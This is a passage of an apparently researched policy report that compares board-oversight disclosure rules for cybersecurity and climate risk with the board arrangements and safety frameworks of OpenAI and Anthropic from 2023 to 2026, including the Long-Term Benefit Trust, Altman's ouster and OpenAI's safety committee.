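These companies normally named a committee even before the rule, so guidance and investor pressure had nearly been enough to secure that disclosure. Their descriptions of how information reaches directors changed more. The share that named the chief information security officer as a source for the board rose by 12 percentage points between 2020 and 2022, and by 42 points in the next two years. Disclosure of outside advisers went from 43% in 2023 to 87% in 2024, when most companies first had to comply. EY presents the series mainly as growth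 in voluntary disclosure, but by 2024 a good part of it was compulsory. There is no comparison group of similar companies that the rule didn't cover, but the doubling in disclosure of outside advisers in 2024 is hard to explain without the rule.

Companies also began to disclose things that Item 106 does not list. Nearly half described response exercises in 2024, up from fewer than a tenth in 2022. Item 106(b) calls for a description of security processes in general, and companies seem to have used exercises to fill it out. Most of the increase probably reflects a greater willingness to disclose exercises, since two-fifths of the country's largest companies are unlikely to have run their first one between 2022 and 2024. EY cautions that companies may act on voluntary matters without disclosing them, so the early figures are a poor guide to what companies were doing.

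These trends continued in 2025, the second year of the rule. According to EY's Pat Niemann, 73% of companies disclosed alignment with an outside framework and 58% disclosed exercises. Some 86% mentioned cyber expertise that a director had or that the board was seeking, although the SEC had decided not to require this disclosure. Companies readily volunteer facts that reflect well on them, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of whether they would also disclose that nobody on the board understands cybersecurity.

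### The dispute over boilerplate

Critics of mandatory disclosure say that it produces boilerplate, the standard phrases that lawyers copy from one filing to the next. There is good evidence that annual reports in general have moved in this direction. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence used software to analyse 10-Ks from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate. New accounting and SEC requirements explained most of the added length. The data end ten years before Item 106, so they cannot show the effect of that rule.

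EY's figures show a small sign of the same problem. In 2024, 95% of the companies said something about how often management reported to the board or a committee, but only 57% gave a frequency of at least annually or quarterly. The others used words such as "regularly" or "periodically". The SEC had proposed requiring companies to disclose how often the board discussed cybersecurity risk and how often management reported to it, but dropped both requirements.

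Defenders of disclosure can answer that vague questions are to blame. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) measured how many names, places, dates and amounts companies included when they described their risks. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific descriptions, and those descriptions helped analysts assess a company's risk. This suggests that investors use such text when it contains facts. The SEC requires companies to tag their cybersecurity disclosures in a machine-readable format, so investors can automatically compare them across companies and from year to year, and easily find paragraphs that never change.

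Generic wording also carries a legal risk. In October 2024 Check Point, a security company, agreed to pay $995,000 to settle SEC charges that it had described intrusions in generic terms even though it knew someone had broken into its own systems. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

The SEC's current leaders make almost the opposite complaint, that governance disclosure changes companies too much. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*, Paul Atkins objects that a company that must disclose whether it has a certain committee may create one to be safe, whether or not it suits the business. He calls this "regulation by shaming". Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106 for a similar reason, according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

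Both complaints can be valid for different parts of the same rule. Companies are likely to give a stock answer when asked to describe their board's oversight in general terms. That is harder to do when the question is specific, such as which committee is responsible, and a company that has to answer "none" may well create one. Whether that pressure is a fault depends on who ought to set standards for boards. A&O Shearman reports that Atkins would leave them to the states. In Delaware, the main standard is the Caremark duty, which shareholders can usually enforce only after something has gone badly wrong.

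### Efforts to repeal the rule

Banks have led the campaign against the rule. On May 22, 2025, five groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argued that public reports of incidents conflict with confidential ones. Under a 2022 law, companies in critical industries will have to report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and the agency must withhold identifying details from the public. The SEC considered this law before adopting its own rule and concluded that reports to other agencies do not give investors the information they need.

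The petition did not seek to change the governance disclosures, but the same five groups soon asked for broader changes. In January 2026 the SEC announced that it intended to reform Regulation S-K to avoid "an avalanche of immaterial information", in the words of Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The groups responded on April 10 by asking the SEC to rescind both Item 106 and Item 1.05, or else to narrow them significantly and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026).

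The SEC does not appear to have proposed either change by late November 2026. In 2025 it withdrew some cybersecurity proposals from the previous administration, but Niemann describes these as rules for brokers, investment advisers and similar firms, and none had taken effect. The SEC's November 13, 2026, proposal on executive pay does not list Item 106 among the provisions it would amend.

A proposal may still follow. Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) describes a three-part programme. The Commission has already issued proposals on categories of company and on executive pay, and Atkins has left the business, risk and governance requirements of Regulation S-K until last. Items 106 and 407(h) would naturally belong in that last part.

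## Climate disclosure becomes law and partly retreats, 2010 to 2026

Climate disclosure, like cybersecurity disclosure, began in the United States with guidance from the SEC. But the later rules grew out of a voluntary international template that asked companies to describe their boards' oversight of climate risk. Britain, the European Union and other jurisdictions turned versions of it into law. The SEC adopted its own version in 2024, but it has never taken effect, and the SEC now wants to repeal it.

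### The 2010 guidance and the 2017 template

In February 2010 the SEC explained how its existing rules applied to climate change. It concentrated on four requirements, none of which concerns the board: the description of the business, legal proceedings, risk factors and management's discussion of financial results. A company had to consider whether a new emissions law or more frequent storms would materially affect it.

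The template came from financial regulators and industry. In 2015 the G20 finance ministers asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The Board created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an industry group under Michael Bloomberg, which published its recommendations in June 2017. TCFD's *2021 Status Report* (2021) lists the eleven recommended disclosures, beginning with "Describe the board's oversight of climate-related risks and opportunities".

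The group's guidance on this item suggested that companies explain how often directors hear about climate issues, whether they consider these issues when reviewing strategy and budgets, and how they monitor progress towards targets. In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring similar details about cybersecurity but dropped most of them.

The TCFD wanted companies to disclose their governance of climate risk even if they judged the risk immaterial. It reasoned that climate change affects nearly every industry, so investors cannot escape the risk by diversifying. The same argument could apply to the worst AI catastrophes, which would damage most of a diversified fund's holdings at once, but not to a smaller disaster that ruined only the developer responsible.

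### How many companies described their boards' oversight

The TCFD used software to search large companies' reports for passages that matched its recommendations. Its 2021 review covered 1,651 companies. Its 2023 review covered 1,365 companies that had reported in each of the three years it examined (Morrison, 2023, *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update*). ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks* gives the 2023 figures for each item.

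| Recommended disclosure | Fiscal 2018 (2021 review) | Fiscal 2020 (2021 review) | Fiscal 2020 (2023 review) | Fiscal 2022 (2023 review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 9% | 25% | 39% | 64% |
| Climate-related risks and opportunities | 38% | 52% | 36% | 62% |
| Climate-related targets | 21% | 34% | 42% | 66% |
| Resilience of strategy under climate scenarios | 5% | 13% | Lowest of the eleven | 11% |

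The two reviews give different results for fiscal 2020. In the 2021 review, companies were half as likely to describe board oversight as to describe their climate risks, and the TCFD criticised them for neglecting governance. In the 2023 review, they were slightly more likely to describe board oversight. The samples differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the software. The TCFD acknowledged that its 2021 method applied a stricter test to passages on governance, which lowered those percentages. The evidence that companies neglected governance is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that disclosure of board oversight grew, because it rose sharply within each review.

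A company can describe a committee in a paragraph, but testing its strategy against different climate scenarios takes a good deal of analysis. ESG Today reports that 90% of companies found the scenario disclosure somewhat or very difficult. The share of companies making all eleven disclosures was 4% in fiscal 2021 (TCFD, 2022) and still 4% a year later (Financial Stability Board, *2023 TCFD Status Report*, 2023). The software checked only whether a relevant passage existed, so the 64% figure does not show how much those companies revealed about their boards.

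In the 2021 review, 35% of insurers and 34% of energy companies described board oversight in fiscal 2020, compared with 6% of technology and media companies. The TCFD thought investors had probably put less pressure on technology and media companies because those companies emit less. They may also have had less to report, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of investor pressure.

### The template becomes law

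Britain first adopted a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company either makes a disclosure or states why it does not. The Financial Conduct Authority, which sets the UK's listing rules, introduced it in December 2020 for companies with a premium listing, then the stricter of the two main listing categories. A company that did not describe its board's oversight had to explain why and say how it planned to provide the description in future.

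New regulations under the Companies Act followed in 2022. They cover listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Unlike the American proxy rules, they also cover private companies with that many employees and turnover above £500 million. Directors may omit some disclosures about strategy and targets if they explain why readers do not need them, but they may not omit the disclosure on governance.

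The foundation that oversees international accounting standards created the International Sustainability Standards Board, which based its June 2023 climate standard, IFRS S2, on the TCFD's work. The Financial Stability Board regarded the new standards as the culmination of the task force's work and disbanded it that autumn, according to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures*. IFRS S2 has legal force only in countries that adopt it. Australia has applied a version to its largest companies since January 2025.

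The EU passed its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive in 2022 and adopted detailed reporting standards in 2023. The standards cover pollution, labour and other subjects as well as climate. They use a broader test called double materiality. A company must report a subject if it matters financially to the company or if the company's own effect on people or the environment is significant. Harm to outsiders therefore counts even if shareholders lose nothing, which is where the American test works worst.

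| Text | Status | What it requires on board oversight |
|---|---|---|
| TCFD recommendations, 2017 | Voluntary | A description of "the board's oversight" |
| UK listing rule, 2020 | Comply or explain | The same description, or the reasons for omitting it |
| UK Companies Act regulations, 2022 | Mandatory | A description of "governance arrangements" for assessing and managing climate risks and opportunities |
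| IFRS S2, 2023 | Mandatory where a country adopts it that way | Who is responsible, "how and how often" they hear about the risks, and how they decide whether they have the right skills |
| EU standards, 2023 | Mandatory | "Whether, by whom and how frequently" directors receive information, and a list of the material issues they addressed that year |

IFRS S2 and the EU standards require much more detail than the UK regulations, which do not expressly mention the board. Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, had to follow versions of these rules written for catastrophic risk. Its head of safety briefs the board's safety committee once a year. Last year the committee discussed model theft but not the use of models to make weapons.

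Halden could probably comply with the UK wording by writing that the safety committee oversees catastrophic risk and the head of safety manages it. IFRS S2 would also require it to disclose that the committee hears about the risk once a year. Under the EU standards, its list of issues would include theft but not weapons, and a careful reader could notice the omission.

None of the texts expressly requires a company to disclose whether a committee can block a decision. IFRS S2 comes closest, because it requires a company to explain how the committee's terms of reference or similar documents reflect the committee's responsibility for the risk. If Halden's charter gave the committee a vote on releases, Halden would probably have to include that in its explanation.

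### The SEC adopts a rule and abandons it

The SEC proposed its own climate rule in March 2022, drawing on the TCFD's framework, and adopted a reduced version on March 6, 2024, by 3 votes to 2. The final rule's paragraph on boards closely resembled Item 106, the cybersecurity requirement. A company that disclosed a climate target would also have had to describe whether and how the board oversaw progress towards it. The SEC again dropped its proposals on directors' expertise and on how often the board discussed the subject. Unlike Item 106, the rule applied to registration statements as well as annual reports (Huber and Pierce, 2025, *SEC Responds to Eighth Circuit, Asking Eighth Circuit to Rule*).

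Most of the rule did not concern boards. It required many larger companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions, and required companies to report the costs of severe weather in notes to their audited financial statements. States and business groups sued, and the cases went to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. In April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided the cases. That August the SEC defended the rule as providing "information directly relevant to the value of investments", according to ESG Today's *Court Orders SEC to Either Defend, Change or Repeal Climate Reporting Rules*.

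In March 2025, after the change of administration, the SEC voted to stop defending its climate disclosure rule but did not repeal it. In July, it told the court that it did not intend to reconsider the rule and asked the judges to "decide the case", according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Status Report on Final Rule on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2025). A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC the work of repealing it, which would have required publishing a proposal, considering public comments and justifying the decision.

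The court declined on September 12, 2025. It put the case on hold and wrote that "it is the agency's responsibility" to decide whether to rescind, change or defend its own rules (Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation*). On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule.

In proposing to rescind the rule, the SEC called it "a dramatic overreach" of the agency's legal authority and bad policy, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The SEC argued that the rule departed from a materiality-based approach tailored to each company and that its costs outweighed its benefits to some investors. The agency received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and told the court on August 31 that it was still reviewing them (Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026)). It does not appear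 to have completed the repeal by late November.

### The dispute over the SEC's authority

The securities laws of the 1930s let the SEC require disclosures that are necessary or appropriate "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Opponents of the SEC's climate rule say this wording covers business and financial information, not a separate body of climate disclosure. They also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take action of great economic and political significance. Congress has repeatedly considered climate disclosure bills without passing one, according to *NCLA Tells SEC* (2026), a statement by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which sued over the rule.

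The SEC argued in 2024 that climate risks affect a company's value, so disclosing them is ordinary investor protection. The dispute is over whether the rule informed investors or tried to reduce emissions indirectly. The objection that it tried to reduce emissions is stronger against the requirement to report emissions than against the paragraph on board oversight, which was much like Items 407(h) and 106. But the SEC put both in one rule, and the proposed repeal would remove both.

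The courts may never decide whether the rule is lawful. If the SEC rescinds it while the case is pending, the court could dismiss the case as moot, according to DLA Piper (2026). On May 8, 2026, the challengers asked the court either to strike down the rule without argument or to schedule a hearing. Later commissions would find it harder to issue a similar rule after a judgment that the SEC lacked authority than after a repeal. A&O Shearman sees little certainty that the current SEC's changes will outlast the administration.

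Listed companies must still disclose material climate risks under the SEC's general rules (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Item 407(h) also requires them to describe the board's role in risk oversight. But no federal rule in force specifically requires them to disclose who on the board oversees climate risk.

### Retreat in Europe and California

The EU has kept its requirements but applied them to far fewer companies. The TCFD's 2021 report put the number of companies that the directive would cover at nearly 50,000. In February 2025 the European Commission, citing the burden on business, proposed removing about 80% of companies from its scope. Legislators first postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. The final version, adopted in February 2026, cut the scope further than the Commission had proposed and generally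 limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. It kept the double materiality test. The Commission also set out to shorten the reporting standards, so the 2023 wording on boards may not be kept in full.

The headcount threshold would be a poor fit for AI developers. A model's danger depends on its capabilities, and a company with fewer than 1,000 employees can train one that many governments consider dangerous.

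California tried to fill the federal gap with SB 261, which required companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks, using the TCFD's template or an equivalent. Companies using the template would have had to describe their board's oversight of those risks. On November 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blocked the law while a challenge continues, according to Simpson Thacher (2026). The court held that SB 261 compelled noncommercial speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. It allowed California to keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy because it regarded those figures as commercial speech.

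The ruling is preliminary, but it could affect other laws that make companies describe how they see a risk, including laws on frontier AI. A requirement only to name the responsible committee and state how often it met might be easier to defend, because those are facts about the company rather than opinions about the future.

### Why the template became law in some places

With a common template, regulators did not have to invent a set of disclosures, and companies operating in several countries had reason to prefer one set to many. By October 2021, eight jurisdictions had announced reporting requirements in line with the TCFD's recommendations. Two years later, every member jurisdiction of the Financial Stability Board had requirements, guidance or expectations on climate disclosure, or had taken steps towards them (Financial Stability Board (2023)). The template's origin probably helped,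 because the regulators who adopted it belonged to the body that had commissioned it. But the template was not enough on its own, since the SEC had it too.

Investors also pushed for the disclosures. The TCFD's 2022 report describes a campaign in which 700 investors, with over $68 trillion in assets, pressed the largest corporate emitters to follow its recommendations. In 2021, 457 investors asked governments to make the disclosures mandatory. The TCFD considered investor demand a main cause of its success, though it had an interest in showing that demand. Its evidence that investors used the disclosures came from a survey with only 42 respondents, as it acknowledged.

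Many large companies already described their boards' oversight by the time governments acted, so complying with a law would have taken them little extra work. The rise in disclosure from 39% to 64% between fiscal 2020 and 2022 was not entirely voluntary, because Britain's listing rule took effect during those years and companies elsewhere could see that similar rules were coming.

Britain and the United States differed most clearly in legal authority. The UK's financial regulator could put the template into its listing rules, and legislation then made much of it compulsory. The SEC had no new law from Congress and relied on broad statutes that do not mention climate. A change in the Commission's majority was enough to end its support for the rule.

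The EU's legislators had undisputed authority to pass the directive, and they used the same authority to narrow it when political priorities changed. They still had to negotiate and vote on the changes, and the largest companies remain covered. In the United States, the litigation kept the rule from ever taking effect, so companies had no established practice under it to defend.

American investors can still press companies directly by putting proposals to a shareholder vote, though the SEC plans to restrict these proposals. They are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

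## OpenAI and Anthropic make their first board commitments, 2023 to 2024

Regulators and industry groups drafted the disclosures on cybersecurity and climate, but AI companies themselves made the first commitments on catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in 2023, so no securities rule required them to describe their boards. Both had already decided that ordinary shareholder control did not suit a dangerous technology and had built alternatives. By the end of 2024, both had published safety frameworks that gave their directors a role. OpenAI's board had also fired and then reinstated its chief executive.

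### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that boards are pushed to put shareholders' financial interests first because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The company thought this was a poor fit for a technology that could do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over the risk. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may balance profit against the public interest, but the law does not make them answer to the public if they choose profit.

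Anthropic created the trust to provide that accountability. It had written an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. Anthropic then amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust can hold.

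These shares let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the original timetable, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic also gave its newer investors the right to elect one director.

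The trust has five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative became chair. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

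The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Its shares also entitle it to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but Anthropic described no right to approve or block a model's release. The company expected the trustees to ensure that its leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

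A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains board seats. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it, which is reasonable for an untried design, but it did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A handful of large investors might be able to reach a 60% threshold, but few coalitions could reach 90%. Without the percentages or a list of shareholders, readers could not tell how secure the trust was, although it did later get its majority of board seats.

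### The board's part in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic (2023) set a far higher threshold for catastrophic risk than California later did, defining the term as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

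Anthropic said that its board had formally approved the policy, and around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn it described the policy as "a formal directive of its board". In October 2024 the company replaced the policy with a substantially different version.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the trust | The same |
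| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Part of the policy, so the board approved them in advance | Staff choose the tests and must argue that a model falls well short of the danger thresholds |
| Test results | Staff share them "promptly" with the board and the trust | The board and the trust receive full reports before a release goes ahead |
| Release decisions | No decision-maker specified | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
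| Failures to follow the policy | A quarterly report to the board and the trust, or sooner if the failure is substantial | Prompt notice to the board if the risk is material; minor cases may wait for a quarterly summary |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to stop training a model if a test triggered a warning during training and the next level's safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could resume only after revising the policy, either to replace a test that had proved too cautious or to define the next safety level. The board had to approve any revision, so in effect it had to approve restarting the training run.

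The 2024 version replaced the directors' right to approve with a weaker right to be notified. If stronger safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary ones that they judged equally protective and share their plan with the board and the trust. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for directors to approve them in advance. That is probably true, and a board may not be well suited to choosing between biology tests.

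Under Anthropic's policy, directors would receive unusually full notice before a release, including the decision, the underlying report and any comments from staff and outside experts. They could therefore learn that people inside the company disagreed with the decision. Blue Bell's directors had no such way to learn about listeria. Anthropic also promised a way for staff to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to one or more directors. The policy did not state how long before a release the board would receive these documents.

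Anthropic promised to publish summaries of the reports, release some information about breaches of the policy, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. It did not promise to disclose what directors did with this material.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI's structure was older and, on paper, gave its directors more power. A nonprofit controlled the for-profit arm that OpenAI had set up in 2019, and most of the nonprofit's directors were independent. Investors in the for-profit arm could not vote these directors out.

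On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board ...". Its statement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, gave no examples. Employees and investors revolted, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned. Within days the board agreed to take Altman back. According to TIME, three of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, gave up their seats.

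Former directors have since described how little they knew, most fully in a 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, claimed that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board carry out its oversight.

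Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, as summarised in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She also said directors were concerned that he had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

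None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. But their accounts of the launch agree, and whether management told the board about a product is a simple matter of fact.

A more serious allegation has weaker support. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit governance as something he intended to prove, and the expert answered that no board could accept such conduct. The expert was assuming the allegation was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

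OpenAI's board had every formal power over the company, including the power to stop a release, but it was not notified before ChatGPT launched in 2022. ChatGPT was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the board would have had no better chance of stopping the release of a dangerous system.

### The outside review

OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's ouster. The investigation ran from December 2023 to March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes.

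According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They also had not realised that firing him would destabilise the company, according to Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). Altman rejoined the board.

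The finding about safety is narrower than it sounds, because directors who think a chief executive is keeping things from them cannot know whether his products are safe. They may therefore have grounds to dismiss him even if they cannot point to a dangerous product. Toner and McCauley took roughly this view in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

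The summary did not describe the incidents that had led the board to lose trust in Altman, so readers could not judge whether he had misled the directors or they had misjudged him. Shareholders in Blue Bell and Boeing had used company records to reconstruct what their boards knew, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could ask for its minutes. The public learned more only from a podcast interview Toner gave in 2024 and from Musk's lawsuit two years later.

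### The power to reverse a decision

A month after the dismissal, OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. Staff would rate each model from low to critical on each risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI committed to release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

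Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Preparedness team tests the models and sends a monthly report to management, the board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board may then "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

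The board already had that power as OpenAI's highest authority, as it had just shown by firing Altman. But directors would now automatically receive a monthly report from the team that ran the tests, along with the documents behind management's decisions. One weakness was that management could change how often the report appeared.

The board's power to reverse a decision is a form of the right to block, but the framework set no minimum interval between a decision and a release. If the chief executive of Halden, the imaginary developer, decided on June 10 to release a model on June 12, and the board next met on June 20, the directors could reverse the decision only by withdrawing a product that customers were already using. OpenAI included two worked examples in the framework, one of a model that becomes dangerously persuasive and one of a forecast that a model will reach the critical level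 in cybersecurity. In both examples, the board reviews management's decision and does not change it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they surpass human intelligence. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Toner and McCauley then criticised OpenAI's governance in *The Economist*. Two days later the board created a Safety and Security Committee, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reported.

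Six of the nine members that OpenAI (2024) announced for the new committee on May 28 worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The other three were outside directors, including Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of safeguards for which several of its own members were responsible. In *Letter to OpenAI*, the Office of Senator Schatz asked whether the company planned to involve independent experts in bodies such as this one.

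On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, as the committee had recommended. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board the month before, became chair. The table draws on OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

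| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The names and backgrounds of all four: Kolter, Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman | How the board judged their independence |
| Powers | Authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed; approval of a new company-wide safety framework | Whether the committee can delay a release alone, and by what vote |
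| Briefings | Management briefs it on safety tests before major releases; it also gets regular technical and monitoring reports and meets safety staff | Which releases count as major, how far ahead the briefing comes and how often the committee meets |
| Work so far | It reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a new reasoning model | Whether it asked for any changes or considered a delay |

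The words "along with the full board" leave unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself or needed the board's agreement. This is the most important question because Altman sat on the full board but no longer on the committee. He would take part in a board decision, but four outside directors could overrule him if the committee could act alone. In February 2025 OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the board. The company may have changed the rule or just shortened the sentence. No law required it to publish a charter, which would have settled the question.

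The o1 review is also weaker evidence of independent oversight than it appears. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, four days before it announced the change, so the review took place while the chief executive and his staff were still on the committee.

Removing the employees took away members who understood the tests, and of the four members who remained, only Kolter worked in machine learning. D'Angelo had co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer website, and Seligman had been general counsel of Sony. Regular meetings with safety staff could make up for some of the lost expertise, provided those staff felt free to disagree with management in front of directors. OpenAI kept the committee through its 2025 restructuring. Under the later OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, management still decides whether to accept the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the committee oversees those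 decisions.

### The Seoul commitments

A week before OpenAI created the committee, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which it would consider its models' risks intolerable.

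On accountability, the companies agreed to develop internal governance frameworks, keep them under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the commitments. On transparency, they agreed to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to its benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain any role outsiders played in assessing the risks and checking compliance.

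The Seoul text does not mention boards of directors, unlike the 2017 climate template. A company could meet all of the text's governance commitments by putting an employee in charge of safety and giving that person a budget.

The companies therefore responded differently. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that the document helped to satisfy the commitments, and it specified what its board would receive and approve. OpenAI published a statement of its safety practices for the summit. Its progress report before the Paris meeting had two sentences on the board's committee. The first said that the committee had been created, and the second said that it oversaw major releases and could delay them. OpenAI did not report how many releases the committee had reviewed or whether it had delayed any.

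### Tallarita's argument and the replies

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that corporate governance alone cannot contain catastrophic risk from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried to reduce the influence of the profit motive by changing who chooses the directors. But an AI developer needs capital, computing power and scarce technical staff, and the people who supply them can leave regardless of what the company's charter says.

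OpenAI's crisis was Tallarita's main evidence. The company's investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors gave way even though they had complete legal control. Tallarita reasoned that if private governance fails under that kind of pressure, governments have to control the risk through regulation.

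One reply is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had not warned important stakeholders or made a full inquiry. Their public explanation to employees was a single vague sentence. A board that had shown its staff alarming test results might have kept many employees' support. This is plausible because OpenAI employed many people who took catastrophic risk seriously, but it is untested, and employees who owned shares in the company would still have had a great deal of money at stake.

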